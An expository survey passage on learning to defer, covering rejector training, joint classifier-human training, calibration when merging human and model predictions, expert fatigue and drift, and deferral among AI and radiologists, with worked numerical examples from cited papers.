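Retraining a large model can cost too much, so some researchers leave the model unchanged and train only a rejector. One method in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) trains a small rejector to predict a number that is +1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the original model is right and 0 otherwise. The average of this number is h − p, so the rejector learns the difference without estimating either accuracy.

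*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) compares two reweighted versions of the data. One gives more weight to cases the model handles well, and the other to cases the expert handles well. A small network learns to tell the two versions apart, and the system defers the cases that look most typical of the expert's version. A temperature setting controls how sharply errors reduce a case's weight. At 0.5, the value in the paper's main tests, a correct answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one about 0.14. If the model is right on 60% of similar cases and the expert on 90%, the average weights are 0.65 and 0.91, and the network's ideal score for the model's version is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.91), or 0.42.

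The designer can change the share of deferred cases without retraining by moving the cut-off. At very low temperatures, however, the score depends on the ratio of the two accuracies instead of their difference. An input on which the model is right 10% of the time and the expert 20% would then be deferred before one on which the model is right 50% of the time and the expert 90%, although deferring the second improves accuracy four times as much. A temperature of 0.5 puts these two inputs in the right order. The consistency proofs cover only one deferral cost at a time, with a matching cut-off.

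Soen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 and medical images, with neural networks as the experts. All methods did about equally well on clean data. When the training data had wrong labels, rare classes or a specialised expert, the new method usually came first or second. Predicting the difference directly worked better in two of those settings but failed badly in another.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that uses a fixed language model and learns the model's accuracy during use, from delayed human feedback on some cases. It evaluates the system by deferral regret, the loss from imperfect choices about who answers, rather than by calibration error.

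### When the estimate itself matters

If the system only has to choose who answers, an inflated estimate of the person's accuracy does no harm as long as it is on the correct side of the model's probability of being right. Suppose the person is right 75% of the time and the model 70%. If the person's estimate comes out above 100% and is clipped to 100%, the system still defers, which is correct. But if an error carries a penalty of 1 and asking the person carries a penalty of 0.10, the model should keep the case, because deferring gains only 0.05. With the clipped estimate, the gain appears to be 0.30, so the system defers.

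A limit on the person's time creates a similar problem. If the person can take only one of two cases, the system must identify which one gains more from deferral. It would defer the inflated case, with an apparent gain of 0.30, instead of one with a true gain of 0.20.

The estimate also matters when people act on it directly. A hospital might ask for a second opinion whenever the first doctor has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, but an estimate clipped to one would show no risk. Verma and colleagues used estimated accuracies to choose a group of experts, whose majority vote decided the case. The simplest version of their method chose too many experts, and the excess was larger with softmax estimates than with one-vs-all estimates. A more robust selection rule removed most of the difference between the two.

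A person's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A constant estimate of 77% would be about right on average but too low early and too high later. The paper's rejector therefore uses whether the person's recent answers were correct. In simulations on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, the team was more accurate with this rejector than with one that ignored time. The rejector learns about the person only from deferred cases, so its information goes out of date while the model is answering. It also keeps the 2020 softmax form, so its estimates of the person's accuracy can still exceed one.

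## Training a classifier for the person it works with

If a clerk is going to read every envelope with messy handwriting, making a sorting machine better at reading messy handwriting doesn't help. Its designer could train it to concentrate on the rest of the mail, even if that makes the machine less accurate across all the mail. Several research groups have used this idea to design training losses that score the decisions of the person and the model together, instead of the model's answers alone.

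### Deferring to a specific decision-maker

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer as an extension of abstention. Their model either predicts or passes the case to a decision-maker whom the designer cannot change, such as a judge. For each past case, the training loss is

(1 − π) × model's loss + π × person's loss

where π is the probability of passing the case on. Chow's fixed penalty is again the special case in which the person's loss never varies.

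Madras and colleagues had little data on real decisions, so they trained a second neural network to simulate the decision-maker. One test used records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. They made the simulated judge unreliable by flipping 30% of its predictions for younger defendants. The model learned to defer more often on older defendants, and at each deferral rate the team was more accurate than one whose model did not account for the judge's weaknesses. The best teams also beat both the judge and an ordinary classifier. But the simulated judge's input included whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which reveals the answer for those who had. A real judge would not have that information, so the test probably overstates the benefit of deferring.

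### Why separate training can fail

Mozannar and Sontag use an example with two groups to show what can go wrong when a designer trains the most accurate classifier possible and only then adds a rejector. The person classifies everyone in the larger group correctly, partly by using information that the model lacks. The model is linear, so it can only separate the two labels with a straight line, and no single line suits both groups. Training the classifier alone favors the line with the fewest errors overall, which may fit neither group well. If the rejector sends the larger group to the person, the classifier can use the line that fits the smaller group.

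Suppose there are 600 cases in the larger group and 400 in the smaller one:

| Classifier | Accuracy on larger group | Accuracy on smaller group | Classifier alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 70% | 70% | 70% | 88% |
| Trained with the person | 50% | 95% | 68% | 98% |

Training with the person makes the classifier slightly worse by itself but raises the team's accuracy by ten percentage points.

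Mozannar and Sontag tested the idea on 200 randomly generated problems of this kind. Their method beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1), but only after they changed their loss to ignore the true label whenever the person was right. With the full loss, the person and classifier together did no better than with separate training, because the classifier was still being trained to fit every case.

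### Galaxies and breast cancer

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, compared separate and joint training using answers from real people. Their system looks at each case and decides whether to pay a cost c for a person's answer. It aims to maximise the average of

q × (utility with the person's answer − c) + (1 − q) × utility without it

where q is 1 if the system asks and 0 if it doesn't. The utility can be plain accuracy, or it can penalise some mistakes more than others. In the "fixed" versions, the researchers trained the classifier alone and then fitted a rule for when to ask. In the "joint" versions, they trained both for the team's result.

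Joint training requires q to vary smoothly between 0 and 1. Wilder and colleagues mix the two answers, giving the person's answer a weight of q and the model's probabilities a weight of 1 − q. They apply an ordinary classification loss to the mixture and add a penalty of c × q for asking the person. Suppose the person is right and the model raises its probability for the true label from 0.2 to 0.8. With cross-entropy, the loss falls by 1.07 if q is 0.1 but by only 0.06 if q is 0.9. Training therefore puts little emphasis on improving the classifier in cases that the person will handle correctly. If the person is wrong, the same improvement lowers the loss by 1.39 whatever the value of q, so training directs the classifier towards the person's mistakes.

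They also tested a version that calculates whether the person's answer would improve accuracy enough to justify asking. It uses three networks, which predict the true label, the person's answer, and the true label given that answer. If the model has a 70% chance of being right without help and an expected 90% chance after asking, the expected gain is 0.20, so the system asks when c is below 0.20. This calculation needs calibrated probabilities, so they applied Platt scaling to each network and refitted it at intervals during joint training.

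One task was to sort galaxies into five classes. The person was a single volunteer from the Galaxy Zoo project, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the truth. The other task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using 127 slides from a competition called CAMELYON16. Pathologists working under time pressure supplied the human answers, and a pathologist with unlimited time supplied the truth. The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss, which combines errors with the cost of asking, for the version that calculates the value of an answer. The ranges cover different costs of asking:

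| Task | Network | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 hidden units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
| Breast cancer | One layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| Breast cancer | Two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| Breast cancer | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.0% | 0.0% to 2.3% |

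The gains were large only for the simplest galaxy model. Wilder and colleagues write that joint training always matched or beat the fixed versions, but it was slightly worse at some costs, where the figures are negative. When they counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, the average gain for the largest breast cancer network rose from almost nothing to 1.7%. With only 127 slides, some of the breast cancer differences were not statistically significant.

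About 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region containing 10% of the slides. Joint training lowered the model's error rate there from 29% to zero. Because 10% of 127 slides is only about 13, this amounts to roughly four fewer errors. But joint training also led the model to make more errors in a region where the pathologists were almost always right.

### Why flexible models gain less

Joint training helps when a classifier has to give up accuracy on some inputs to improve on others. Specialising has no benefit for a model flexible enough to predict the most probable label for every input, because that label is the best answer regardless of who handles the other inputs.

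In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) put limits on the gap between separate and joint training for tasks with two labels. They measure a model's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines in a plane. If the classifier's VC dimension is D, some combination of data and person makes separate training worse than joint training by at least 1/(D + 1). This minimum is 25 percentage points for lines in a plane, but only 0.1 for a classifier with a VC dimension of 999. For a well-chosen pair of model families, the gap is also no larger than the rejector's VC dimension divided by D.

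These limits describe the worst case with unlimited data. With little data, joint training can help even a flexible model. Mozannar and Sontag trained large networks on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a simulated person who knew five of the ten categories. Their loss gave the person and classifier a combined accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 62.3% from training one network to classify images and another to predict the person's reliability.

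### Advice that a person can accept or ignore

In the systems above, the software decides when to involve the person. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a model that gives advice on every case, which the person either accepts or ignores. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving the case personally costs λ in effort. If the person is right with probability a, accepting is the better choice when the model's confidence is at least

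a − λ / (1 + β)

The main tests set the person's accuracy to 100%, β to 1 and λ to 0.5, which puts the threshold at 0.75. The person then always earns 0.5 for solving a case.

Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise what they call expected team utility. With these settings, an accepted case scores 2r − 1, where r is the probability that the model gave to the true label. A case that the person solves scores 0.5 whatever r is. Log loss (cross-entropy) falls whenever r rises. Raising r from 0.55 to 0.70 lowers the log loss by 0.24 but leaves the team utility at 0.5, because the person solves the case either way. Raising r from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers the log loss by only 0.17 but raises the team utility from 0.6 to 0.9. Training for the team therefore favours confident, correct answers over small improvements on doubtful cases.

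The table gives results for linear models, before and after switching from log loss to expected team utility. Actual payoff is what the team earns if the person follows the threshold. The last two datasets are artificial.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected team utility | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fico (credit risk) | 72.9%, 48.2% | 0.487, 0.500 | 0.575, 0.500 |
| German (credit) | 75.4%, 73.9% | 0.529, 0.529 | 0.594, 0.575 |
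| Recidivism | 66.9%, 49.9% | 0.485, 0.500 | 0.520, 0.500 |
| MIMIC (hospital deaths) | 88.1%, 87.7% | 0.694, 0.760 | 0.800, 0.765 |
| Moons | 88.5%, 86.5% | 0.687, 0.766 | 0.790, 0.784 |
| Scenario1 | 85.8%, 69.3% | 0.524, 0.626 | 0.593, 0.654 |

Expected team utility rose on five of the six datasets (for Scenario1, the paper's text gives the new value as 0.606 instead of 0.626). But actual payoff fell on all four real datasets, and did so again with small neural networks. An exhaustive search over simpler linear models produced the same mismatch between expected utility and actual payoff, so poor optimisation can't be the whole explanation.

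The formula for expected utility is a likely cause. Suppose a calibrated model is 80% confident. A person who accepts its advice is right 80% of the time and earns 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 on average. The formula instead uses the probability the model gives to the true label, which is 0.8 when the model is right and 0.2 when it is wrong. This probability averages 0.68, so the formula values the advice at only 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36. That is below the 0.5 for solving the case without the model, so training may push the model to report low confidence on cases where its advice was worth taking. If the model reported 100% confidence while still being right 80% of the time, the formula would give the correct value of 0.6. The formula therefore rewards overconfidence, although Bansal and colleagues describe expected utility as an incentive for calibration.

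On Fico, the retrained model became uncertain about every case, so the person solved them all. This lowered the payoff from 0.575 to 0.5, which is what the person would get without a model. The recidivism figures fit the same explanation. Bansal and colleagues did not test the models with real people, whose reliance on advice also depends on what the software shows them.

### What happens to the probabilities on deferred cases

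In the two-group example, the classifier trained with the person is right on only half of the larger group. A linear classifier's confidence rises with distance from its line, whichever group a case belongs to, so it may give many of its answers on the larger group a confidence of 0.95. This does no harm while the person handles those cases. If the person leaves, a confidence cut-off will accept the wrong answers along with the right ones. As with the lender's altered model, no correction based on the score alone can fix this.

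The risk depends on how a loss treats deferred cases. The full Mozannar-Sontag loss keeps training on the true label even when the person is right, so in theory the label probabilities can still be recovered. The modified version that did best in their two-group test trains on the true label only when the person is wrong. Suppose an input's best label has a 70% chance of being correct, and the person is right half the time, with errors unrelated to the label. The ideal share is then 0.35 for that label and 0.50 for deferral, so the system defers even though the model is more accurate. If the person is always right, the ideal share of every label is zero. Madras and colleagues' loss also stops training the classifier on a case once π reaches 1, and expected team utility is constant wherever the person solves the case.

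Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, note that fraud analysts often use the model's score as evidence when they review a purchase, but a specialised classifier's score may be useless on those purchases. They also note that the system can't decide these cases itself if the analysts become unavailable. Cao and colleagues saw a similar problem in their CIFAR-100 test, even with the full Mozannar-Sontag loss. The team's error rose sharply when the person could take only a few of the images.

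To avoid this, a designer can train an ordinary classifier first and then train only the rejector, as Leitão and colleagues recommend. Madras and colleagues mention a similar option, which stops the deferral part of the network from influencing the classifier during training. Both give up the benefit of specialisation, which matters most for simple models. A flexible model loses little, and its probabilities remain useful if the person changes.

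### People who tire or fall behind

Even when the same person stays in the job, their performance varies during the day. Mou and colleagues designed a rejector that follows a person's recent record. In simulations based on the accuracy of three real image annotators, it gained 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a rejector that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although 200 answers per annotator were too few to confirm the smallest gain.

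Most of this benefit came from learning when each annotator usually got worse. Withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced the benefit by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when an annotator departed from their usual pattern. It added 0.58 points when one annotator's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person's accuracy as depending on how many cases they have already handled. In one simulated pattern, accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% as the person warms up and then falls towards 50%. Each deferral therefore affects the person's accuracy on later cases. The system uses reinforcement learning to spread deferrals over a session, within limits on the person's total workload. It was more accurate than earlier methods when the model handled the same share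 of cases. However, the fatigue was entirely simulated, and the person's chance of an error did not depend on the difficulty of the case.

A person can also have too many cases waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* adds a queue to the deferral decision. In its experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer from the language model, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts are always right but have a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round. These figures imply that, in the final round, the system should defer an answer if its chance of being right is below 69% when the queue is empty, or below 35% when four questions are already waiting.

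The system receives correct answers only for reviewed questions. If a few early reviews make the model look too reliable, the system can stop deferring similar questions and never get the reviews that would correct the mistake. To prevent this, the method uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough reviews. The researchers compared this method with a shortcut that treats the share of the model's 20 generated answers that agreed as a calibrated probability. On a set of medical questions, where agreement was a poor indicator of accuracy, the shortcut led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. It was competitive on two sets of mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative.

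*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) presents a method that also learns during use and covers cases where the experts' availability and skills change. In a test with three groups of image annotators, the method learned to send images to the better-suited groups.

### The need for human answers

Joint training normally requires a person's answer to every training case. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraud analysts might review only 5% of purchases, chosen because the model was unsure about them. The analysts would not have nearly enough time to label the rest. Some methods for teams need every analyst's answer to every case, so a team of ten would have to provide ten labels per case.

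Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for 5,000 images and none for another 50,000, so they trained a network to predict where the person would be wrong and used its predictions in place of the missing labels. The person and classifier together reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for separate training. The 5,000 images were chosen at random, but Leitão and colleagues argue that the cases people review in practice are unusually hard, so predictions based on them may fail on ordinary cases.

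Training the classifier and rejector separately requires fewer human answers, because only the rejector needs them and the classifier can learn from all cases with a known outcome. Charusaie and colleagues also propose active learning, in which the system chooses the cases for the person to answer that would help it learn most about where they make mistakes. This avoids relying on cases the person has already reviewed, but it still takes some of their time.

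Other researchers try to learn more from a few expert answers. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, summarise each expert from a small number of examples and use the summary to generate artificial answers for training. On three datasets, the results quickly approached those of a system with complete data. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), which Leitão co-wrote, describes a way to train the classifier and rejector with limited data. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of a trained rejector to decide when to defer.

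Missing answers remain a problem for the newer losses. Montreuil and colleagues, whose separate outputs did best with large groups of experts, assume that each training case comes with the experts' answers. They acknowledge that missing answers and changes in the experts' behaviour would require a different model.

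## What a rejector must know about the human: a calibration analysis from 2026

A rejector may be unable to learn the information it needs about a person, even from complete records of that person's past answers. Nalisnick and colleagues studied this limit in June 2026. They assumed the person and the model are both calibrated and worked out what happens to that calibration when a system merges their answers or chooses between them.

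### Describing knowledge as groups of cases

Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a partition, which is a grouping of the cases. They use partitions to describe what each team member knows, with each group containing cases that the member can't tell apart. Suppose 20% of large moles and 4% of small ones are cancerous. A dermatologist who can judge only size gives probabilities of 0.20 and 0.04. A second dermatologist who also looks at the border might give 0.35 to large moles with ragged edges and 0.10 to the other large ones. Both are calibrated, but the second knows more because their partition is finer.

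The person and the model can have different partitions, and the person may also use information the model lacks. The system receives only the person's answer, not their probability. Nalisnick and colleagues treat this answer as a random draw from the person's belief, so a dermatologist who believes a mole has a 35% chance of being cancerous says "cancer" 35% of the time.

### How little one answer reveals

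Suppose a dermatologist correctly gives one group of lesions a 90% chance of being cancerous and an equally large group a 60% chance. The model can't distinguish the groups and gives every lesion a 75% chance. If the dermatologist says "cancer", the best merged probability is 78%, because that is the share of lesions with this answer that are cancerous. If the dermatologist says "not cancer", the best merged probability is 66%.

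These figures are right on average and for the model's single group, but wrong for both of the dermatologist's groups. After the answer "cancer", 0.78 is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, in general, the best possible merged prediction keeps the model's calibration, because the system receives the model's full probabilities. They also prove that it loses the person's calibration whenever the same answer can come from two of the person's groups that differ in risk and that the model doesn't distinguish.

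They checked this in a simulation with two labels, in which the person and the model each sorted cases into four groups. The merged prediction had an ECE of zero when measured within the model's groups. Within the person's groups, its ECE was 0.144 when the person and the model had separate information and 0.090 when their information overlapped, probably because the model's output then carried some information about the person's group. With separate information, a positive answer on cases in the model's third group leads to a merged probability of 0.69, although the true probability ranges from 0.31 to 0.88 across the person's groups.

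Asking the person several times would reveal more of their belief if each answer were a fresh draw. Three answers of "cancer" would raise 0.78 to 0.83. The other remedy Nalisnick and colleagues suggest is to multicalibrate the model on the person's groups as well as its own, but then the model already has much of the information the person could add.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula that merged a clerk's reading of a digit with a model's probabilities comes from *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021). The formula uses the person's past error rates, taken from a table called a confusion matrix. In one example, a person called a bear a dog, while the model gave "bear" a probability of 0.78. The merged probability for "bear" was 0.74, so the merged answer was correct. On a set of small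 photographs, the person was wrong on 4.6% of images, the model on 6.1%, and the merged answers on 2.9%.

The level of the model's confidence matters here. If there are two labels and the person is right 90% of the time on each, the model overrides the person only when its confidence is above 0.90, so an overconfident model overrides too often.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the merged probability keeps the model's calibration if the two members' groups are independent given the true label, as the formula assumes. This assumption usually fails when both members look at the same image.

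Suppose an image has a 70% chance of being a seven and a 30% chance of being a one, and the model gives these probabilities. A clerk who sees the same image has no extra information, so the probability of a seven should stay at 0.70 whatever the clerk says. In past records, this clerk read 90% of true sevens and 20% of true ones as sevens. If the clerk says "seven", the formula gives 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.06), or 0.91. If the clerk says "one", it gives 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.24), or 0.23, and the team switches to the less likely label. If the clerk calls 70% of such images sevens, the team gets 58% right, while the model alone would get 70%.

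The formula has counted the same evidence twice, once through the model and once through the clerk. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the formula's probabilities will be wrong if the model's own probabilities are correct, provided that the person's answers are related to the labels and the images don't fully determine the labels. A finer partition therefore improves the model on its own but can make the formula less reliable.

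Kerrigan and colleagues measured how much the two members' answers depended on each other once the true label was known, with zero meaning no dependence. The dependence was 0.03 to 0.04 for the small photographs. On ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted photographs in 16 categories, it rose from 0.12 at the lowest noise level to 0.31 at the highest for one network. Merging reduced that network's ECE from 0.072 to 0.040 at the lowest noise level but raised it from 0.073 to 0.085 at the highest. The merged answers were still more accurate than either member's at both levels.

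One possible remedy is to model the dependence directly. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) describes a method that does this for several classifiers or experts, with independence as a special case.

### When a better calibrated model made a worse team

Double counting suggests that the best calibrated model might not make the best team. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-16H, using about 29,000 answers from 145 people. They varied a network's temperature, which changed its confidence but not its answers. When they merged each version's output with a human answer, the best calibrated version never made the best team.

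An earlier result from Kerrigan and colleagues seems to conflict with this. With the same type of network on the same images, temperature scaling lowered the team's error rate from 7.5% to 6.0% at the lowest noise level. But their recalibrated network still had an ECE of about 0.07, so it may not correspond to the best calibrated version in the later comparison. Correcting severe overconfidence can help a team even if further improvements in calibration do not. At the highest noise level, where dependence was strongest, temperature scaling barely changed the error rate of this network's team (19.5% without it and 19.6% with it).

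The second test used HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images with patient details. The model saw only the images. All four "humans" were trained classifiers, which allowed the researchers to control what each one saw:

- With a simulated human who saw only the patient's age, sex and lesion location, the best calibrated model made the best team by every measure.
- With one who saw the image and the patient details, the third-best calibrated model made the best team.
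- With one who was a copy of the model, the worst calibrated model made the most accurate team.

The last result makes sense if the worst calibrated model was extremely overconfident. The copy's answers add nothing, so the team does best when the model overrides them. In the digit example, a model that overstated its 0.70 as 0.90 would have kept "seven" when the clerk said "one".

### What the rejector has to separate

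When a system delegates instead of merging, each answer comes from one member, so neither member's calibration is lost. But the rejector, which follows the optimal deferral rule, has to determine which member is more likely to be right. It divides the cases into its own groups and uses the person's average accuracy in a group as the estimate for every case in it.

The main theorem on delegation is that a calibrated rejector makes the best choices exactly when none of its groups mixes cases the person should answer with cases the model should answer. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on each of two equally common kinds of scan. If a doctor is right on 99% of one kind and 85% of the other, the rejector can treat them as one group. Its estimate of the doctor's accuracy, 92%, is wrong for both kinds, but it correctly defers every scan to the doctor. If the doctor is instead right on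 95% and 60%, the average is 77.5%, so the rejector leaves every scan to the model and the team gets 80% right. Separating the two kinds would raise this to 87.5%.

This demand can grow as the person learns. Suppose a dermatologist is right on 75% of one kind of lesion and the model on 80%, so the model should answer. The dermatologist then learns a new warning sign and is now right on 95% of the lesions that have it. The rejector now has to recognise the sign too. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that in the extreme the rejector would have to incorporate the person's knowledge, which might make the person unnecessary.

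That conclusion doesn't always follow. If an expert is better than the model on every case, the rejector only needs to always defer. A rejector can also identify lesions that a dermatologist handles well without being able to tell which of them are cancerous.

The researchers also recommend giving the rejector the model's probabilities as an input, which most systems don't do. Without them, a rejector might group the smudged ZIP codes from the earlier example with the unusual handwriting. The clerk is 60% accurate on the smudged codes and 97% accurate on the handwriting, so the rejector would estimate the clerk's accuracy at 78.5% for both. It would then defer the smudged codes, where the model's confidence is 0.70, and keep the handwriting, where it is 0.90. Both choices are wrong because the clerk's actual accuracy is below the model's confidence on the smudged codes and above it on the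 handwriting. With the model's probabilities, the rejector could tell the two groups apart and estimate the clerk's accuracy separately for each.

However, the theorem calculates the team's error as if the model's accuracy on every case equalled its confidence. Calibration guarantees this only on average within each of the model's groups. Suppose the model gives two equally common kinds of scan a confidence of 0.70 but is right on 90% of the first and 50% of the second, while a doctor is right on 80% and 60%. The rule defers the first kind to the doctor, because 0.80 is higher than 0.70, and leaves the second to the model, because 0.60 is lower. The team gets 65% right, less than the 70% either would get alone. The opposite choices would give 75%. The rejector therefore needs estimates of the model's accuracy that are as fine-grained as its estimates of the person's.

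### Information the rejector cannot see

A doctor may have examined the patient, while the rejector has only the scan. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time. The doctor is right 95% of the time when the examination was informative and 50% when it was not, and each happens equally often. The rejector can't distinguish the two cases, so it can use only the doctor's average accuracy, 72.5%. Since this is higher than the model's 70%, it should defer every case, and the team gets 72.5% right. If the rejector also had the result of the examination, it would defer only when the examination was informative, and the team would get 82.5% right.

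More training data or better calibration on the scans can't recover the missing ten percentage points. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes which member of the team is better. If the doctor were right either 95% or 75% of the time, deferring would always be the best choice.

They suggest that merging is more natural than delegation when the person has a lot of private information, because the person's answer carries some of it, though it may not carry enough. Suppose the question has two possible answers, the model's confidence is always 0.70, and the doctor's and model's errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right 53% of the time, so the merged answer always follows the doctor and is right only 72.5% of the time. The merged probability is more informative, at 0.86 when they agree and 0.53 when they disagree.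 If the doctor also reported whether the examination was informative, the team could reach 82.5%. With or without that report, the doctor has to look at every case.

A system can find out where a person tends to have useful extra information. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) group cases that look the same to every model in a chosen family, then test whether the person's answers predict the outcome within each group. Suppose half the patients in a group have a collapsed lung, and the best the models can do is give everyone a probability of 0.5, which has a mean squared error of 0.25. If a physician says "yes" for 80% of the patients who have the condition and 20% of those who don't, predicting 0.8 after "yes" and 0.2 after "no" lowers the error to 0.16. On real chest X-rays, human judgment could improve the predictions for groups that made up nearly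 30% of patients, even though the physicians did not beat the algorithms on average.

A person's answer can also be useful without being accurate. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who tracks changes in temperature well but always predicts too high. Ordinary deferral uses the forecast unchanged, so the rejector may learn to avoid this forecaster. The paper's system learns a correction and applies it to the answer, so its rejector has to estimate the forecaster's error after correction. This is difficult early on, when a bad correction can make a useful expert look worthless, so the method gives experts some benefit of the doubt. On four test datasets that involved predicting numbers rather than choosing labels, it had a lower combined total of errors and fees than seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

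### Why combining calibrated predictions has no free lunch

If both members stated calibrated probabilities, a team would no longer have to guess a belief from one answer, but *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that it could still combine those probabilities badly. The theorem covers fixed rules that turn the members' probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or following the more confident member. Any such rule that never does worse than the least accurate member must always follow the same member, except when another is completely certain.

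Their proof constructs cases in which a given rule fails. This example uses the same construction:

| Number of cases | Correct answer | First member's probability of "yes" | Second member's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | No | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 0.2 |

Both members are calibrated. The first gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 in 40 cases, 36 of which are "yes", and the second gives it 0.2 in five cases, one of which is "yes". In another 41 cases, the members' roles are swapped. Each member alone makes five errors across all 82 cases. Following the more confident member produces eight errors, as does averaging their probabilities, because both rules result in "yes" whenever one member gives 0.9 and the other 0.2.

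A probability of 0.9 is correct across all the cases that receive it, but among those where the other member gives 0.2, the answer is never "yes". Someone with records of both members' predictions and the correct answers could learn this and make no errors. Learning to defer uses such records, so the theorem does not rule out its success. Peng and colleagues also point out that collaboration can work when the members' predictions are independent.

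The result covers yes-or-no questions judged by accuracy. If the team is judged by squared error, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worst member. The theorem also doesn't cover teams whose members talk to each other. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lets two parties with different information exchange predictions over several rounds. In the example above, the second member would hear "0.9", recognise that this combination always means "no", and reply with 0.

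Their method can match the best linear predictor that uses both parties' information, without either party revealing its data. They also give a case in which no formula applied to the parties' first predictions could do this. The guarantee requires each party to stay calibrated given what the other has just said, which is hard for a person to do. It also doesn't cover every way of combining what the parties know. If each party sees one coin toss and the question is whether the two match, both say 0.5 and the conversation ends.

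### How much depends on a calibrated human

The assumption about the person is that their beliefs are calibrated and their answers are random draws from those beliefs. The second part is odd because someone who is 80% sure of one of two labels would be right 80% of the time by always choosing it, but only 68% of the time by drawing at random. In the ImageNet-16H test, each "belief" combines about six people's answers to the same image, so it reflects disagreement between people as well as any one person's doubt.

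Dropping the random draw loses even more information. The dermatologist with beliefs of 0.90 and 0.60 would say "cancer" every time, and the merged probability would stay at 0.75.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the first part by corrupting the simulated humans' answers in the skin lesion experiment. They replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers with wrong ones, or changed 20% or 40% to one fixed diagnosis. They expected the best calibrated model to make the best team only with the human who never saw the image. This held in 55 of 56 comparisons. The exception combined a weak image classifier with 30% wrong answers, which may have left little useful information.

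The theorem on delegation depends even less on the assumption. It uses only the person's chance of being right on each case, so an overconfident doctor poses no special problem if the rejector knows how often that doctor is right. The no-free-lunch result also holds without the assumption, since a rule that fails with some calibrated people can't be safe for people in general.

The exception for a completely certain member does depend on calibration. Peng and colleagues suggest that one member could make most decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. This is safe if the member who steps in is always right when certain. If a doctor who feels certain is right 97% of the time, and the model is right on 99% of the same cases, letting the doctor override the model makes the team less accurate.

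## Dividing medical images between AI and radiologists

In most deferral systems, either the model or a person answers. But a radiologist can also read an image with the AI's findings on the screen, which may help or mislead the radiologist, depending on the image. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, added this as a third choice. Their rejector can accept the AI's answer, send the image to a radiologist who works without help, or send it to a radiologist who also sees the AI's suggestion.

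### Three choices for each chest X-ray

The main test used Collab-CXR, a public collection of 324 chest X-rays that 227 radiologists assessed with and without AI assistance (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025, *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*). Sun and colleagues used the 14 conditions that the AI had also assessed, such as fractures and an enlarged heart. Each condition on each image is a separate yes-or-no question, and accuracy is the share of these questions answered correctly. Sun and colleagues trained only the rejector, keeping the AI and the radiologists' answers fixed.

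They repeated the experiment on two larger collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. The last two columns show the best version of each kind of deferral:

| Dataset | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI | Ordinary deferral | Deferral with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
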